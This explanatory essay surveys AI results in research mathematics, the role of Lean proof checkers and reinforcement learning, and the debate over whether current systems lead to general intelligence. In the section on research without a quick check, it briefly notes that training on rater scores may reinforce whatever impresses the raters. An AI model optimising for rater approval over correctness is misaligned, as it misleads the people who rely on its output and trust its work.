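Scientific American found that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The magazine attributes such successes to patiently assembling pieces, not to a profound leap. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". That description would also fit much good work by people. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American, in discussing an earlier test, that nothing in mathematics is entirely without precedent.

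The Unique Games proof is better evidence of new ideas, because Moshkovitz describes its central construction as completely new and "bizarre". But people were making progress on that problem too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out their own milestone result at about the same time.

For now, it may be impossible to say what is new in some proofs. Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221*, a newsletter, reports that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, spent six weeks with an unreleased Claude model on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that Lean's maintainers have certified it. The proof reportedly consists of 17 million lines of code, with no version in ordinary mathematical language.

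### Search, proof checkers and reinforcement learning

A system that can check its answers can afford to fail often. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of producing a correct proof, the chance of getting at least one is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and 95 per cent after 300. Lean can then identify a correct proof by checking each attempt. Without a checker, there would be no quick way to tell which of the plausible arguments was right.

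A checker also helps during an attempt. On the Tower of Hanoi, a small chance of error on each move was enough to ruin long solutions. An agent that writes its proof in Lean can find and repair a faulty step before building on it.

Such checking used to be impractical for advanced mathematics because experts took a very long time to translate an ordinary proof into Lean. AI systems can now do much of the translation. In September 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. The process can still take a lot of work. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points with a written proof of 18 pages, and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, as Epoch AI notes.

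Checkers can also help in training, because a program can grade millions of attempts during reinforcement learning without a person reading any of them. OpenAI did not even name the model behind the manuscripts, so outsiders cannot tell how much this kind of training helped it.

### Research without a quick check

In many fields, checking a result takes months, or experts disagree about it. Developers then have to reward a model based on ratings from people or other models, and training may reinforce whatever impresses the raters. Repeated attempts also help less when nobody can quickly pick out the best one.

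The mathematical results already show some of this difficulty. Lean does not check whether a proof is readable, and several mathematicians complained about the writing. Lean also cannot check what a theorem means for physics. According to Woit, OpenAI described part of its Yang–Mills material as a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics, although that theory has no Higgs field, which is an essential part of the model.

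Still, the systems can do some mathematics without formal proofs. In the second round of First Proof, a test that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, four AI systems wrote ordinary proofs for ten problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not published. Expert referees passed at least one proof for each of seven problems.

Evidence from AI research is less favourable. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two projects are a small sample, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach. But the outcome fits the idea that agents do better at tasks with a clear test of success, such as getting code to run, than at judging what the findings support.

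A dispute in biology shows how hard it can be to assign credit. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. So even when a discovery is absent from the training data, it may depend heavily on what people put in the prompt.

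None of these cases directly measures how far training on checkable problems carries over to other research. A direct test would have to give the same research questions to a model before and after such training, and have experts judge the answers without knowing which version produced them. Comparing success in mathematics with failure elsewhere is not enough, because the fields also differ in how much text about them is in the training data and in whether they require experiments.

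These tests also leave out choosing the question, which is part of research. Litt, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, says that in his own work discovering the right statement is often much harder than proving it.

### What the solved problems say about the system

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls results of this kind an existence proof that AI can contribute to research mathematics. These results refute the claim that systems built on language models can only reproduce answers from their training data, but they do not show how reliably a system will solve the next problem. Astra failed on 63 of the 68 Erdős conjectures, although it tried most of them several times.

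The claim must also be about the whole system. In Epoch AI's tests, the model could write and run code, use a computer algebra system, keep notes and delegate work to copies of itself. OpenAI used 10,000 agents for the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Quanta Magazine. Such results therefore do not conflict with the proven limits on a single forward pass.

The tools alone do not explain the successes, because all five models had the same harness and the other four failed on both problems that Astra solved within the budget. Astra solved those two in all ten of its attempts, so its advantage was not luck. But the comparison does not show whether it came from the network's design, its size or its training. To credit the transformer architecture, researchers would need to train a different kind of network on the same data with the same computing power.

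The results also do not show how much data a system needs to learn the methods it uses. Epoch AI gave the models a library of 476,000 mathematics papers, which would take a person about 1,300 years to read at one a day. In an earlier test on other conjectures, access to this library made no difference to accuracy, perhaps because the models had already learned what they needed in training. No mathematician has read nearly that much, so a person and a model that solve the same problem may differ enormously in efficiency as Chollet defines it.

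## What the limits imply for general intelligence

"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, has several meanings, and the evidence supports different conclusions about each. For example, a system that needs far more practice than a person might still learn to do everything a person can do. It would count as AGI under only some definitions.

### What people mean by general intelligence

Some definitions concern the range of things a system can do. A comment article published in *Nature* in early 2026, which Tree of Woe quotes in *Well, That Happened Fast*, starts from the idea of "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" and concludes that such systems already exist. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asks for much more. His January 2026 definition, which Marcus (2026) quotes in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, requires every cognitive capability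 people have. No single person could do all of the things an AGI would have to do under this definition, which include inventing something like general relativity, founding a new genre of art and controlling a body as well as an elite athlete.

Other definitions concern how efficiently a system learns, such as Chollet's ratio of skill to experience. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* that a human being is not an AGI in the usual sense, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and has to learn on the job. He would aim for a system like a brilliant 15-year-old who can learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

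Economic definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". In January 2026, the investment firm Sequoia Capital went further and called agents that can work for long stretches "functionally AGI".

A system that needed a thousand times as much practice as a person to learn each job could still meet the economic definition, because its developer could pay for the practice once and then run a million copies. By Chollet's definition, it would be unintelligent however much work it did. Poor extrapolation therefore directly reduces efficiency, but it reduces breadth and usefulness only if the tasks keep changing in ways that the training data do not cover.

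### Rare cases and the size of the training set

Gary Marcus, who devised the copying task with even numbers, has long argued that the world never stops producing unusual situations, and that a network trained on examples is reliable only on cases that resemble those examples. A general intelligence has to cope with unusual cases too, so in his view collecting more examples will not produce one. Driverless cars are the standard example. Waymo's have covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation, but Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes that one may still inexplicably drive in circles.

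It is hard to dispute that unusual situations never run out. But what matters for a working system is how often they come up, and that depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose the probability of the i-th most common kind of situation is proportional to 1/iᵃ, with a greater than 1. After n examples, the chance that the next situation is of a kind not yet seen falls roughly in proportion to

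1/n^(1 − 1/a).

The table shows how many times more examples it takes to halve that chance.

| a | Examples needed to halve the chance of an unseen kind |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as many |
| 1.25 | 32 times as many |
| 1.1 | about 2,000 times as many |

All three rows contain infinitely many kinds of situation. A developer can lower the failure rate by collecting data in the top row, but has no hope of doing so in the bottom row. Nobody knows which row best describes a typical office job.

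The calculation also assumes that a model fails on every kind of case missing from its training data, which experiments with small transformers show is too pessimistic. Goddard and colleagues' networks handled functions that fell in a gap in their training data, and Moisio and colleagues' networks handled a sentence structure that was absent from theirs. Developers therefore do not have to fill every gap, but in both experiments the networks generalised in this way only after training on very varied data.

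One reply to Marcus on this basis is that developers can widen the coverage, and AI systems can increasingly do it for them. Programs already generate ARC-style puzzles in any quantity, and a model can write new mathematics problems whose solutions a proof checker can grade. Sutskever says he hears that all the AI companies have teams building new environments for reinforcement learning.

But somebody has to work out which kind of variety is missing. Sutskever suspects that researchers take inspiration from published tests because they want good scores on release day, and that this helps explain why models do better on tests than in practical use. Each addition may also help with only a narrow range of questions. François Chollet writes in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* that more than 25,000 people work full-time on correcting language models' failures, and that models often fail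 again when a corrected question is changed slightly.

In his 2026 post, Marcus gives a different reason for thinking "We won't see AGI this decade". He adopts Hassabis's definition of AGI and Hassabis's January judgement that current systems were nowhere near it, however many Erdős problems they solved. That argument is about invention, so better coverage of everyday situations would not answer it.

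### Stored programs and new situations

Chollet bases his argument on training, which fits a smooth curve with billions of parameters to the data and then freezes it. He says a frozen curve can return only what it has stored or a blend of stored things. A new situation calls for a new program, which the solver has to put together on the spot from parts it knows. He concludes that a trained network cannot deal with new situations unless something else searches for the program.

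Chollet distinguishes two ways of forming abstractions. Someone who has seen many beetles can judge a new one by its overall similarity to a few typical ones, and neural networks are good at this. A programmer who notices that two functions share exactly the same structure can write one function to replace both, and he thinks networks have almost no ability to do this. In his example, a few lines of Python will sort a list of any length, but a network that has learned to sort five numbers needs retraining before it can sort ten.

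Parts of Chollet's argument are too strong. Nanda and colleagues' network learned an exact method for modular addition, and Llama3-70B tracks roles in ABA patterns. Chollet also writes that language models are "entirely incapable" of composing functions, but a version of GPT-3 did so on SCAN after Denny Zhou and colleagues showed it how to break up the commands. However, the patchwork of partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found behind Llama's arithmetic is very close to what Chollet describes.

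The word "blend" raises a further difficulty. If a correct answer to a new combination counts as a point between stored programs, then no success by a network could count against the theory. Chollet partly concedes this when he allows that discrete programs could in principle be embedded in a smooth curve, much as a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through any set of points.

Chollet's case for search has better support. By his account, developers scaled up their models by a factor of about 50,000 between GPT-2 and GPT-4.5, and scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose from zero to around 10 per cent. The o3 model then scored much higher, which he calls the first sign of "genuine fluid intelligence" in an AI model. He counts a long chain of thought as a search through possible reasoning steps, so he thinks the newer systems succeed because they are no longer the kind he was criticising.

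The usual reply to arguments from a network's limits is that a chain of thought and tools remove the limits of a single pass through it. Chollet now largely agrees, so the remaining disagreement is about cost and how far current methods can go. At its higher setting, o3 cost more than $20,000 per puzzle, which he compares to cracking a code with a supercomputer. He also wrote that solving ARC-AGI-2 would take "something beyond current TTA techniques". TTA, or test-time adaptation, includes search and any further training during the test. Claude Opus 5 has since solved most of ARC-AGI-2. Outsiders cannot tell whether it uses something beyond the techniques of 2025 or a better version of them, because developers disclose too little about their methods.

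More steps also do little to help a model that cannot find a good way to divide up the problem. In many of the experiments, the researchers supplied the division. Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture is evidence that a system can sometimes find a good division on its own, since the hard part was choosing what to count.

### Predicting text and modelling the world

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, argues that text teaches language models too little about the consequences of actions. Acting sensibly requires predicting those consequences, but writers leave out most of what people know about them because they take it for granted. Learning to predict words does not require a model to learn what the words leave out. In his words, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs."

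AAAI (2025), a panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, supports part of this in its chapter on robots and other agents with bodies. The chapter argues that an agent cannot learn how to act by passively reading text or watching video, whereas one that acts can form guesses about causes and test them. It adds that a body is enough for learning about causes but not strictly necessary.

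Learning to predict can lead a transformer to model the underlying cause when no simpler method works. Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted orbits without learning the law of gravity, which seems to support LeCun, but a transformer given too few positions to fit an ellipse did learn a Newtonian rule. LeCun's claim therefore depends on whether a model can predict text by simpler methods, and for text about much of physical life it probably can.

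The claim also applies less well to current systems than to those of 2022. Developers train current systems on images as well as text, and reinforcement learning lets them act in software environments and observe the results. Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games amount to a model of a world, although a tiny and fully predictable one. A real kitchen is more complex and less predictable, and Hassabis said in January 2026 that robotics was still a long way behind people.

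LeCun has not softened his position. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he suggested in May 2026 that current language models are not intelligent at all, because real intelligence is shown by solving new problems without prior training. Taken literally, this standard would exclude people, because they bring years of experience to any new problem. Chollet is more careful, writing that no intelligence could cope with a future that had nothing in common with the past, and that minds succeed because new situations are mostly recombinations of a small number of familiar elements.

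### How much data it takes to learn

Sutskever complains that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a language model's training data and knows much less, but would not make some of the mistakes the models make. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 110 million words in 15 years. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens gets nearly 100,000 times as many.

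Sutskever concludes that people have a better method of learning, which today's training lacks, and that the existence of people proves such a method is possible. He accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, which our ancestors did not need.

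Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thinks the models resemble the first. This would explain how a model can win programming contests and yet respond to a request to fix a bug by introducing a second one and then bringing back the first.

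People's ability to do mathematics is weaker evidence that they have a better learning method than it seems. Programming, for example, is a recent skill, but it may still owe a lot to evolution because it may draw on inherited abilities for language, planning and reasoning about objects. Patel suggested in the interview that pre-training on text might stand in for evolution, or for childhood. Sutskever saw some similarity to both, but also large differences.

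If pre-training does play that role, the fair comparison is between an adult and a trained model that are both new to a task. The results are then much closer. Astra was more efficient than the human baseline in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but students did better than models from late 2025 on Chen and colleagues' everyday analogies.

Another reply is that people extrapolate unevenly too, as they did in the experiments with curves and on the ARC puzzles. This is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to generalise perfectly, but not to Sutskever, who is comparing how much experience each learner needs. *Transformer*'s reporter passed a driving test after 50 hours of supervised practice. At 30 miles an hour that is 1,500 miles, and Waymo's cars have driven more than 130,000 times as far. A driverless taxi has to be much safer than a new driver, and the reporter had been looking at roads since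 childhood, but these differences seem unlikely to explain so large a ratio.

None of this shows that inefficient learners must stay narrow. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports Sutskever's fairly mild prediction that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming what AI can do. He also says he has ideas about the missing principle but cannot discuss them, so nobody outside his company can assess them. He allows that the brain's neurons may do more computation than people think, in which case a better method alone might not close the gap.

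### Learning after training ends

Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, including o1 and o3, left the company to work on a problem he considers fundamental. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he says that when a model fails, it has no good way to update "its beliefs and its internal knowledge". He would not call a system AGI unless it could work through difficulties and get itself unstuck. He concludes that current models do not qualify, because their weights stay fixed after training.

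Researchers who are more optimistic about the current approach accept much of this. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said in May 2026 that reasoning keeps getting more general, and that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI. He still thinks they cannot learn from experience or make real breakthroughs. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, argued in 2023 that language models could be part of a general intelligence, but that gradually improving them would not be enough to reach one.

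Tworek's complaint covers both getting unstuck during a task and carrying the lesson over to later tasks. Getting unstuck no longer looks like a firm barrier. Astra solved nearly everything in ARC-AGI-3 once it could keep its reasoning between moves, and agents that write proofs in Lean can repair their own faulty steps. But the models lack a way to carry what they learn into later tasks.

An agent can write notes for itself, which works well for facts, such as which supplier is always late. Notes work poorly for skills, much as reading a book doesn't teach someone to swim. The alternative is to keep training the network, but several experiments show that this can be harmful. After further training, some of Panwar and colleagues' transformers lost their ability to fit new functions, and Zhao and colleagues' pretrained models developed narrow habits.

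This may be the most important gap for the economic definition. Patel remarks that a new employee at a company like Sutskever's probably becomes productive within six months. An agent with fixed weights and a file of notes remains, in some respects, as inexperienced as an employee in their first week. Patel also points out that if someone solved this problem, copies of one model could learn different jobs at the same time and pool what they had learned, which people cannot do. The resulting system might surpass any person even if it never improved its own design.

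### What the fallen barriers prove

People who expect the current approach to reach AGI often point to the sceptics' past claims. Critics said that networks could not combine familiar words in new ways, that language models would stay near zero on ARC, and that they could not do original mathematics. All three claims have proved wrong, at least in their original form. *Transformer* says there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, only a hunch that such a crude method could not be enough.

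The sceptics answer that a system can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. In the 1970s Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI, proposed chess as a goal because it seemed to need perception, reasoning, memory and study. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but researchers learned very little about intelligence from it. Chollet concludes that once a task is fixed, engineers can use data or hand-written rules to make a system skilled at it.

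He has a point, but anyone can make this reply after any result. It is more convincing from someone who said beforehand what would change their mind. Chollet did so with ARC, and he revised his view when o3 passed the first version. Hassabis has also named his conditions, such as a new theory of physics on the scale of general relativity, which would be hard to explain away.

Most of the barriers fell after developers added long chains of thought, reinforcement learning and tools. Many sceptics had said that bigger models alone would not be enough, so both sides can cite this history in their favour. Optimists see researchers finding a way round each obstacle within a few years, while sceptics see progress that depended on new techniques, with no guarantee that the next one will be as easy to find. The record is a reason to distrust any claim that a particular test is out of reach, but it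 is weaker evidence about continual learning, where there has been no comparable jump.

### What researchers believe, and who has changed their mind

Sceptics often cite the survey in AAAI's March 2025 report. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling existing systems would produce AGI. The report's phrase is "scaling up current AI approaches", which is broader than transformers or language models. Respondents could also answer "unlikely" while expecting a new idea to lead to AGI soon.

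The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67 per cent gave academia as their main affiliation, 19 per cent worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and just over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 per cent those on robots and embodiment. It would therefore be wrong to read the 76 per cent as 361 of the 475. AAAI warns that the respondents on embodiment were self-selected, and the same caution applies to those on AGI.

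Respondents also estimated how much of a system would have to be symbolic AI, meaning explicit rules and logic, for it to reason at a human level. About 62 per cent said at least half. Their answers are hard to interpret because there is no obvious unit for measuring that share. When a language model writes a proof and Lean checks it, one could call the system half symbolic, or nearly all neural, since the checker is a small program that people wrote years ago.

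The survey's age is a bigger problem. Its respondents had seen o1 and the preview of o3, but not the high scores on ARC-AGI-2 or the solutions to open problems in mathematics. This makes it weak evidence of what researchers think now, though it is still good evidence of what a largely academic group thought in early 2025.

Of the people in this debate, Hassabis has changed his position most visibly. In January 2026 he put AGI five to ten years away, or 2031 to 2036. A few months later, at Stanford, he said around 2030, plus or minus a year. The two ranges meet at 2031, so the change is smaller than Marcus's post about "two" Hassabises suggests. Marcus agrees with the January estimate. LeCun held to his position in May. Chollet's concession about o3 came earlier. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) is not a reliable guide to his current view, because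 it reprints a charge he made in 2024, before o3, that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years.

### The alternatives and their evidence

LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is working on world models, systems that learn how the world changes and how actions change it. His design is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A language model predicts the next token itself. JEPA predicts a compressed description of what comes next. If x is what the system sees now, y what it sees later and a the action in between, training reduces

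‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²,

where E is a network that compresses each view into a list of numbers and P predicts the later list from the earlier one. The system can then ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. If E gave the same list for everything the error would be zero, so the designers have to add a safeguard against this. To choose an action, the system tries out several in its model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

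A robot running V-JEPA 2, a version of this design from Meta, followed commands to move objects it had never seen. This is extrapolation, but to new objects in a familiar task, which is also the kind that transformers handle best in language. *Transformer* reports that planning with such models is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks. V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers, so LeCun disagrees with the language-model companies mainly about what to train a network to predict, and less about the network's architecture.

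Neurosymbolic systems combine networks with explicit rules. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI panel, works on such a project at IBM and so has a stake in the question. In *Beyond big models*, she tells Brodsky that a language model might propose an answer and a symbolic component might check whether it is logical. Chollet wants to go further and have the system write its own programs. The attraction is that a correct program, like the one for sorting, extrapolates perfectly.

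Finding the right program is hard. With 50 basic operations there are about 10¹⁷ possible programs of ten steps, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need about three years to try them all. Chollet proposes using a neural network to guide the search, as intuition guides a programmer. But the system would then find only programs that the network can guide it to. Voigt and colleagues' formula-writing transformers, which do a small version of this task, had more trouble when the answer needed an unfamiliar kind of formula. Mathematical proofs in Lean are probably the best results so far from pairing a network with formal rules, and the networks that produced them were language models.

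Continual learning has attracted investment, but there is very little public evidence for it. Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion, and Sutskever expects any system it builds to go through a period of trial and error in each job, as a new worker does. The closest published results come from test-time training on ARC puzzles. That method adapts a network to one small problem, and its success does not show that a network can keep learning skills for years without losing old ones.
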